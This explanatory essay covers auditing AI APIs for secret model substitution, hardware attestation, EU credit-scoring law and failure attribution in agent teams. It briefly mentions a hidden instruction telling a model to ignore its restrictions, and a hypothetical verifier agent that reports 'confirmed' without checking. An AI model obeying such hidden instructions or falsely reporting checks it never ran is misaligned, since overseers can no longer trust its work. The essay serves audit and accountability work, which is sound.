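Other simple checks fail too. On the academic test MMLU, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% when compressed to 8 bits, a gap so small that few auditors could afford enough queries to measure it reliably. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style told different models apart about 98% of the time, but did no better than guessing when one model was a compressed copy of the other. Turning off the randomness and looking for identical text doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from copies of the same models that the researchers ran themselves.

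Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence that software alone can provide, because they are very sensitive to the weights. But they vary a little between chips and between programs, and the auditor needs the weights to compute the correct values. A provider can also stop returning the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and several others didn't return them.

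### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues treat the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the API a set of prompts, typically 25, and collects ten answers to each. The auditor then does the same with a reference copy of the model and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

To measure the difference, the auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Let $k_{PP}$ be the average count for two reference answers, $k_{QQ}$ for two API answers, and $k_{PQ}$ for one of each. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

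$$D = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}.$$

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 9. Then $D = 12 + 14 - 2 \times 9 = 8$. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and $D$ would be close to zero. To see how large $D$ can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recalculates $D$, repeating this many times. The auditor rejects $H_0$ if the original $D$ is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

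With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with a completely different one, the test always detected the change, except when both models were from the Llama family. In those cases, its power could fall to about 75%.

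In the summer of 2024, they then tested real services offering four of Meta's Llama models. They examined 31 endpoints, each of which was one provider's offering of one model. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepted a match with either of two common levels of precision. Even so, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed every test and Amazon Bedrock had the next most failures, while Azure and Together.ai had none. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and reports that no provider saw the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

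These results show how providers ran Llama models two years ago, and all four models are now old. They don't show that any provider swapped one model for another. For Llama-3 8B, Perplexity's answers were about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but in the published sample they mainly look less varied. All three continuations of a passage about a book give the same publisher and year. A provider running the right weights could cause this by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, although the researchers had requested a temperature of 1. Together.ai passed every test even though it said it used quantisation.

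### When only some answers come from a substitute

A provider that wants to avoid detection can use the substitute for only a fraction of requests. If 5% of answers come from a substitute, chosen independently each time, the chance that 20 queries include none of them is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If a provider randomly sends 5% of queries to a substitute model, more than a third of 20-query audits will receive only genuine answers, and no statistical method can detect the substitution from those answers. An auditor needs 59 queries for a 95% chance of getting at least one substituted answer. With sticky routing, where the first query in a session determines the server for the rest, an audit that sends all 20 queries in one session has a 95% chance of missing the substitute. An auditor should therefore open a new session for each query.

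An auditor who receives substituted answers may also fail to detect them. In an experiment with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, Cai and colleagues found that when the compressed version wrote only 20% of the answers, Gao's test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Ordinary customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider could also spot the audit and use the genuine model until it was over.

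Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test to avoid this. It sends 100 prompts of the kind that real users write, once each. The auditor runs each prompt 100 times on a reference copy and gives every answer a score. The score depends on where each of the answer's tokens came in the reference model's own ranking of possible next tokens. It is the average of the logarithms of those positions, so an answer made up entirely of the model's first choices scores zero. The auditor then finds the position of the API's answer among the 100 reference answers:

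$$r_i = \frac{1}{100}\left(\#\{j : s_i > s_{ij}\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_i = s_{ij}\}\right).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the API's answer to prompt $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the score of the $j$-th reference answer, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank among the reference answers, so the hundred values of $r_i$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster, for instance near 1 because the API's answers often contain tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability, a standard test of uniformity rejects $H_0$.

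Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%. For models compressed to 4 bits, the averages were between 0.39 and 0.64, slightly to clearly better than Gao's test on the same number of API answers. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the average was 0.049, about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce if no model had been substituted. An 8-bit copy may behave so much like the original that missing it does little harm, but the test can't establish that.

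Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on live services. For a Mistral model that Hugging Face was serving, Gao's test found a difference in every trial, while their own found one in 19%. Gao's test did so because each answer was missing a space at the start, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, Gao's test found a difference in only 21% of trials.

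### Honest providers also differ

The missing space is an example of a harder problem. Two honest providers can run the same weights with different chips, precision, software, and temperatures. They can also add a default instruction to every prompt or apply a penalty for repetition. All of these change the answers, and providers seldom document them. If an auditor compares a provider with one reference copy under one set of settings, rejecting $H_0$ may mean only that the provider made different choices.

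*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) changes the null hypothesis to deal with this. The new hypothesis is that the provider runs the named model under some legitimate configuration, without specifying which one. The method distinguishes substitution from a change of settings by how probable the answers are under the named model. A change of settings tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, while occasional substitution leaves most answers alone and adds a few that are very improbable.

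For each answer, the auditor uses the model's weights to calculate

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

The surprise $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token at position $t$. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise expected at that position. All three depend on the assumed temperature $T$. The auditor picks the $T$ that brings the sum of the whole batch's scores closest to zero, which cancels most of the effect of the provider's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for that count, the auditor runs the model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in only 5% of simulated audits, and uses the highest of these counts. In one of the main experiments, an endpoint failed if more than 5 of its 200 answers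 scored above 3.

Mei and colleagues work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies and evaluated their own method. Across 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and most were below 1%. They had no independent proof that these endpoints were honest, so they relied on a short probe and the providers' metadata and documentation. To simulate cheating, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from their own copy of the named model. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

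The table shows the power of a 200-request audit when a provider claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but sometimes uses something else. The answers were up to 400 tokens long, and the providers chose the settings.

| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
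| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Substituting a model from another company is risky, even at 5%. Substituting an earlier version of the same model is much safer, and the method almost completely misses the substitution in the last row. The last two rows are supposed to use the same weights, so the large difference between them presumably comes from how the two sellers run the model, unless the other provider was serving something else. Either way, the method detects more than changes in weights.

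Under the same broad definition of honesty, Mei and colleagues report that both Gao's test and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution. The earlier results addressed a different question, so they don't conflict with this finding. Both older tests look for a shift in the whole batch, but legitimate settings produce such shifts too, so a threshold lenient enough to pass every legitimate configuration also passes the substitutions. The two tests may still work well for an auditor who knows the provider's settings. Mei and colleagues also had to adapt both tests, and researchers don't always get the best results from a rival's method when they adapt it.

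Someone also has to decide which configurations count as legitimate. Mei and colleagues include repetition penalties because Qwen's developer uses one. Without those configurations, their audit of short answers would have flagged the developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. They also include compressed weights, so their method isn't meant to catch the quantisation that Gao and colleagues set out to find. One provider openly added its own instruction to every prompt, and it failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Endpoints with 4-bit weights almost always passed the audits with short answers. A bank that had paid for full precision might well want those endpoints to fail. Its contract could settle which configurations are legitimate by specifying the precision and settings along with the model's name.

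Every method in this section that checks for a named model requires that model's weights, so an outsider can't use any of them to confirm that a request for a Claude or GPT model went to that model. These methods also work on batches of requests, so even a perfect audit of the bank's document reader could show only that a substitute handles some share of the requests, not which model misread the electrician's tax return.

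### Proof from the hardware

Identifying which model produced a single answer requires a record made when the model ran. A customer who distrusts the provider needs a record that the provider can't forge. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the rest of the computer can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and weights in that area and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The customer checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with the published one for the model they asked for. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, which many AI companies use, can run models this way.

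Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the sealed version produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer, and the first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. A busy provider could probably accept this, though the researchers tested only a small model on one chip. Purely mathematical proofs that a given network produced a given output also exist, but they are far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network.

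The main limit of attestation is that it needs the provider's cooperation. Statistical tests work without it, but the providers most likely to substitute models are also the least likely to offer attestation. Customers also need a reference fingerprint for comparison. Anyone can compute one for an open-weight model if the software around it is also open. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish the fingerprint, and customers would be trusting the developer instead of the reseller. They would also be trusting the chip's manufacturer.

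Attestation can confirm which software ran, but not that the software works. One of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 came from a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic was running the code it intended to run, so the fingerprint would have matched even as the answers got worse. In the case of the misrouted requests, a signed fingerprint could have shown a customer that a server had an unusual configuration, but only if Anthropic had published its usual one.

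### Old safety tests and new faults

Suppose the bank tests its document reader on 10,000 tax returns before using it and finds that it misreads 0.3% of them. The supplier later starts sending 5% of requests to a cheaper model that misreads 6%. The overall error rate rises to

$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 6\% = 0.585\%,$$

almost double, and the cheaper model now causes slightly more than half of all errors. The bank's file still contains a careful test with a good result, and nothing in it is false. It just doesn't describe the system that the bank is using.

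The same applies to tests for dangerous behaviour, where even a small change to the model can matter. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, it soon continued Wikipedia passages in a measurably different way, although the training had nothing to do with Wikipedia. Different wording isn't necessarily less safe, but the result means that a provider can't assume an update for programmers leaves other behaviour unchanged, and a customer who never hears of the update can't ask about it. Zhu and colleagues also tested a more worrying change, a hidden instruction to the model to ignore its restrictions. Their test detected this reliably, but it only helps customers who run such a test.

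Not knowing which model answered makes faults harder to fix, because engineers usually start by reproducing them. If an engineer at the bank puts the electrician's return through the reader 20 times, there is at least a 36% chance that it comes back correct every time because the cheaper model never processes it. The engineer would naturally conclude that the scan was fine and the electrician had made a mistake. Anthropic had similar trouble with its compiler bug, when the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there anyway as a precaution. They could do this because they knew what they had changed and when, whereas the bank has no such record for its supplier's system.

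The bank can at least watch for changes. Gao and colleagues point out that their test can use the API's own earlier answers as the reference instead of a copy of the model, so it also works for closed models. The bank could save a few hundred answers on the day it finishes its safety tests, send the same prompts every week, and repeat the safety tests whenever the answers shift. It still wouldn't know what had changed, and it would probably miss a substitute model that handled only one request in twenty.

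## Credit scoring in EU law: whose system made the decision

The bank can at least test its supplier, but the electrician has no access to any of the models and has to rely on legal rights. If the electrician and the bank are in an EU country, most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually give their own view, ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

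This wording fits a company that runs its own model and acts on the output. Many lenders instead buy the score from a credit agency, and then it is less clear which company made the decision.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will repay their debts about as reliably as the rest of the group. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) usually known as SCHUFA, describes how a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors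 and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only passed on information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. The duty to explain the logic falls on the company that makes the automated decision, so the agency would not have had to explain the score. The lender might have had to, but would have been unable to, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The German court that referred the case saw this as a gap in legal protection. The CJEU agreed, and saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 if the law treated the score as mere preparation for someone else's decision.

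The judges therefore checked whether the score itself met the three conditions in Article 22.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

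A score is therefore a decision in its own right when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then falls under Article 22 and has to explain the score. The CJEU did not rule on whether SCHUFA had acted lawfully. That depended on whether a German statute validly authorised the scoring, a question for the German court, which had serious doubts.

The ruling closes the gap, but its test depends on how the lender behaves, which the applicant can't see and the agency may not know. The test is easy to apply when a lender refuses people with low scores in "almost all cases", but the judgment gives no threshold for a lender that refuses, say, 70% of them, or one that weighs the score against several other factors. The same score from the same model could therefore be a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does. Telling which it is requires the bank's records of how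 it treated people with different scores.

If an agency ran the electrician's risk model and the bank refused everyone above a 20% chance of default, the 31% estimate would almost certainly count as a decision, and the agency would have to explain it. The document reader is a harder case because its misreading of the income as 14,200 also settled the outcome, but copying a figure from a tax return isn't an evaluation of the electrician. The ruling is about scores that predict whether someone will pay, so it probably covers the company that produced the score but no one earlier in the process.

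The GDPR also gives people the more ordinary right to see the data a company holds about them and have errors corrected, which would help the electrician more here. The bank's file would show an income of 14,200, and the electrician would spot the mistake immediately without knowing which model had made it.

### How much explanation is enough

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic to her. The agency claimed trade secrecy and went to court, where it lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court held that this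 didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score. CK then asked Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to enforce it. The council refused because it considered that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had given her no new information since the ruling.

CK challenged that rejection in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed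 very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because a person can't use either to contest the decision. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out that its system is complicated.

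The judges also suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court might find it a sufficient explanation to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The auditor found this out by rerunning the electrician's application. A company can tell an applicant, "With an income of 41,200, your estimated risk would have been 12% and we would have approved the loan," without examining the model's internal workings. It can therefore give at least this kind of explanation for a model that its own engineers can't interpret.

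Such an explanation can easily mislead, though. A model with 200 inputs has many combinations of changes that would reverse a refusal, and the company chooses which to report. The rerun must also use the model that made the original decision. If the company has since replaced that model, or a router sends the rerun to a different one, the result may change for reasons unrelated to income. The company therefore needs to know which model it used in order to describe the procedure it "actually applied".

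CK's two conflicting results raised the same difficulty. The CJEU held that CK was entitled to see the profile the agency had produced for the phone operator if the agency had withheld it. If the two results did differ, the agency also had to explain the difference. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish what had happened.

On trade secrets they took a middle course. A company that considers the information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with EU law, because the balance has to be struck case by case. (The Vienna court called this arrangement, in which only an official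 sees the material, a "black box", which gives the term yet another meaning.)

This arrangement is better for CK than a flat refusal because an authority with the formula and the data can check whether the explanation is true. But it helps only people who persist. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in her favour and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### Scoring people with models they can read

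Much of this litigation would be unnecessary if the agency used a model simple enough to show to the customer. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objects to the common practice of training an unreadable model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. The second model can't match the first in every case, or it could replace the first. Some of its explanations must therefore be wrong about what the first model computed, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. Rudin argues that people should build a readable model from the start for decisions such as bail, parole and credit.

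She also points out that complicated models make input errors harder to notice. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can draw on more than a hundred factors, and a typing error in one can change a person's score without anyone realising.

An additive model is one readable alternative. For a chance of default $p$, it might be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debts}) + f_3(\text{years at address}).$$

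Here $b$ is a constant and each $f$ is a curve that the lender can print, showing how much each possible value adds to the total. If the bank's risk model worked this way, the electrician's estimate of 31% would correspond to a total of −0.80, and the corrected estimate of 12% to −1.99. Misreading the income added 1.19. The bank's 20% limit corresponds to −1.39, so the electrician's total was 0.59 too high, about half of what the income error added. Unlike an attribution graph, this sum is the model's entire calculation, and a loan officer could follow it with a printed chart.

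The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Inaccuracy harms applicants as well as lenders, because a worse model leads lenders to refuse more people who would have repaid and approve more loans that people can't afford. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) provide some evidence for the objection. They compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data, and several did better than logistic regression, the simple method the industry had long used. Rudin replies that for data in tables, where each column means something, the gap is usually small and often disappears once people have prepared the data carefully. She also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple.

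More recent evidence mostly supports her. Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. Modern additive models can fit a curve of almost any shape for each input, while plain logistic regression fits a straight line, so the 2015 result is weak evidence about them. But Hollmann and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on artificial tables, beat the leading methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. A large lender has far more rows than that, so it's unclear how much this matters for credit.

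An average over 20 datasets doesn't show what a particular bank would lose, and a small difference in accuracy may be worth a lot of money on a large loan book. It seems reasonable to expect a lender that wants to use an unreadable model to measure the difference on its own loans first.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is much weaker for the model that reads documents. A scanned tax return reaches that model as pixels, and no one can write a short scorecard for turning pixels into figures. Even with a fully interpretable risk model, the bank might not know which of two networks had misread the page.

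### Logs under the AI Act

To find out whose system made a credit decision, a bank needs a record. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to keep one. The version of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. A bank that builds and uses its own risk model is both a provider and a deployer.

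The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Mondaq's *IA Act banque et assurance*, these include systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. The table shows the duties most relevant to tracing a credit decision.

| Article | Duty | Who has it | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
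| 19 | Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Monitor the system and keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to the person affected | Deployer | 2 August 2026, on one reading |

The first three were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The new date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, is 2 August 2028. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital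 Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so late standards alone will not postpone them again.

The same article describes an exemption that may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already in use when these rules take effect falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that puts a risk model into service in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might never have to keep these logs for it.

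It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 starts to apply. The article is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, and a Future of Privacy Forum timeline (FPF, 2026) shows that the Act's general start date didn't change, except for provisions with their own dates. That suggests the right has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed chapter. A bank's lawyers would probably argue that, legally, no high-risk credit systems exist until December 2027, and that argument isn't obviously wrong.

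Once it applies, Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* will go further than the GDPR in one way. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, even if they aren't solely automated. An applicant could use it when a loan officer had seriously considered the case and the score was only one factor. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the duty falls on the deployer. In OQ's case that would be the lender, which didn't know how the agency had calculated her score. A lender could describe how it used the score and what else it considered, but it would depend on the agency for any further explanation.

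### Whether the logs would identify the model

None of this helps the electrician's bank find the faulty document reader unless the logs record which model ran, and the Act doesn't clearly require that. The second paragraph of *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. The third paragraph sets minimum contents for the logs, but only for a category of biometric systems. For other systems, the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

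The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment. Arguably, a log can't be used to detect such a change unless it records when the model changes, which is a decent argument for naming the model and its version. But if the provider described its router from the beginning, switching between two models is part of the plan and not a substantial modification. The log might then not have to include the change that makes a decision hardest to trace.

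Suppose all the duties are in force and the bank's system is new enough to be covered. The risk model is clearly high-risk. The bank controls its logs, and any competent engineer would record the version number in them.

An outside firm sells the document reader to many kinds of customers for turning scanned pages into figures. Its purpose isn't to judge creditworthiness, so by itself it probably isn't high-risk. The Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, which can keep a system out of the high-risk category. The firm may therefore have no duty to keep logs.

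The bank might still have to make its whole credit system traceable, including the parts it buys. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. The bank could use this to demand that every figure come with the name and version of the model that read it. However, the Act doesn't explicitly require this, and a contract might provide only for a general description of the product. If the supplier gets its models from a third company, it needs a similar clause in its contract with that company, and a customer can rarely check what happens beyond its direct supplier.

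Even if every company keeps a log, an investigator has to match the entries by time unless the companies share a request number for each application. The Act doesn't require one, though US rules now do for share orders. If the firm reads 50 pages a second and the bank's log is accurate to the nearest second, about 50 pages could be the electrician's. The firm could narrow this down by searching its models' outputs for the figure 14,200, if it stores them.

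The entry might also be false, because a log that copies the model name from an API response records only what the supplier claimed.

Logs may also be deleted before a case is decided. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection authority, which decided her case almost 20 months later, in June 2020. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them long before then. Banks may have to keep theirs longer, because the Act lets financial institutions store these logs with the records that financial law already requires, but the firm with the document reader isn't a bank.

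So the logs would very likely identify the risk model, which worked correctly. They would identify the model that misread the tax return only if the bank had negotiated for that information in advance and the supplier's records were accurate.

### Presumptions in place of a missing record

EU law also deals with missing evidence by letting a court assume what the claimant can't prove. The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) does this for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

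Under the directive, a person can claim only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property other than property used exclusively for work, and for the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. A credit refusal is none of these, and the recitals state that purely economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability. The electrician could not use the directive to claim for the lost loan, however good the evidence.

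The outcome is different if the same error causes an injury. Suppose the document reader is part of a clinic's software and misreads a dose of 1.5 mg on a scanned prescription as 15 mg, and the patient becomes seriously ill. The patient would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But once the patient has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the software's manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective.

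The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. If the AI Act required the clinic's software to keep logs and the software couldn't, the missing logs would count in the patient's favour. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

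Another presumption applies when a case is too complex to prove even after disclosure. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult for the patient to prove, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of them the patient can't prove. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions, and good logs would be its best way to do so.

The patient also doesn't have to identify the faulty part to get compensation. The manufacturer is liable for defects in the parts it built into the finished product, and if the supplier of a defective part is liable too, the patient can claim the full amount from either. This is close to the sceptic's proposal for control without identification, which looks like a good one for injuries. This rule also gives the manufacturer a reason to demand the traces that the AI Act leaves vague.

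There are no equivalent presumptions for credit refusals. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have given people with fault-based claims similar help in obtaining evidence and proving causation. Those claims could have included discrimination by a high-risk system. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

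The electrician's best route to compensation is probably the GDPR, which covers financial loss as well as distress. The electrician would have to prove a breach of the regulation and an actual loss, such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan from another lender. The bank would then have to prove that it was not responsible in any way. If the outside firm had also broken its own obligations, each company could be liable to the electrician for the whole loss, and the two would have to divide it according to their shares of the responsibility. Without a record of what the document reader did, they might have little evidence for deciding those shares.

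## Finding the agent that caused a failure in a team of agents

Even with a complete record, someone would still have to work out which step was decisive before settling those shares. This task, called failure attribution, is harder when a team of agents plan, search and check each other's work, because an error can pass through several of them before anyone notices. A log may run to hundreds of steps, and the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents. Since 2025, researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and name the agent and the step responsible. Developers are the most likely to use such a tool, because they need to know which agent's instructions, tools or model to change.

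### Two rules that blame different agents

The trace of a failed run is a sequence of steps, numbered 1 to $T$, with one agent acting at each. Failure attribution means identifying the decisive step, $t^*$, and the agent that acted then. The result depends on how "decisive" is defined.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark (a standard set of test cases), uses a counterfactual definition, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, restate. Take step $t$, replace the agent's action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the system carry on from there. If the task now succeeds, step $t$ was a decisive error. A run may contain several of these, and the definition picks the earliest:

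$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(t)}) = 1\}.$$

Here $\tilde{\tau}^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. Their decisive step is the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\}.$$

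Taken literally, this formula would place the decisive step towards the end of most runs, because a lucky recovery is nearly always possible. Chen and colleagues therefore take each agent's role into account. If one agent makes a mistake that a later agent is supposed to catch, the run is still recoverable, and the decisive step is where the later agent fails to catch it.

Suppose the bank gives its loan applications to a team of three agents, and the electrician's folder contains two tax returns. The latest shows an income of £41,200, and the other, from the first year of trading, shows £16,800.

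1. The planner asks for the income on the latest return.
2. The searcher opens the older return and reports £16,800.
3. The verifier, whose instructions are to compare every figure with the latest return, replies "confirmed" without opening it.
4. The planner sends £16,800 to the risk model, and the bank refuses the loan.

Under the counterfactual rule, the searcher is responsible, because step 2 is the earliest step whose correction gets the loan approved. Step 1 contains nothing to correct. Correcting step 3 would also get the loan approved, because the verifier would send the figure back, but step 3 comes later. Under TraceElephant's rule, the verifier is responsible, because the run was still recoverable after step 2 and failure became certain at step 3.

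If the verifier is instead told only to check that each figure is a number, and not to compare figures with the latest return, the searcher is at fault under both rules. Both agents behave exactly as they did before. The only difference is one sentence in the verifier's instructions, which a log of the agents' messages wouldn't include.

Both rules seem defensible. The counterfactual rule identifies where the error entered, and TraceElephant's identifies the safeguard that failed. A bank would need to repair both the searcher, which would otherwise keep opening the wrong returns, and the verifier, which would otherwise offer no protection against the searcher's next mistake.

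Real logs are often less clear. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run from Who&When in which the answer had to satisfy a condition about a five-minute walk. The failure became visible at step 19, but Wang and colleagues consider the log unclear on whether it came from an omission by the planning agent at step 14 or carelessness by the web-browsing agent at step 16. Their own method has a sensible rule for assigning fault when a team is stuck in a loop. The planner is at fault if it keeps giving the same command despite repeated errors, while the other agent is at fault if it keeps failing as the planner tries new strategies.

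### When no single vote made the difference

Both rules assume that one step made the difference, but sometimes no single step did. Suppose the bank decides the electrician's application by a majority vote of three models, and all three wrongly vote to reject it. Changing any one vote still leaves a 2–1 rejection, so the counterfactual rule finds no decisive error, and its formula takes the minimum of an empty set. If the models vote in turn, TraceElephant's rule picks the second vote as the decisive step, because rejection becomes inevitable at that point. It therefore holds a model responsible only because that model happened to vote second.

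Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who work on the theory of causation, proposed a graded measure in 2004 that handles such cases. To find how responsible a vote is for the result, count the smallest number $k$ of other votes that would have to change before this vote became decisive. The degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

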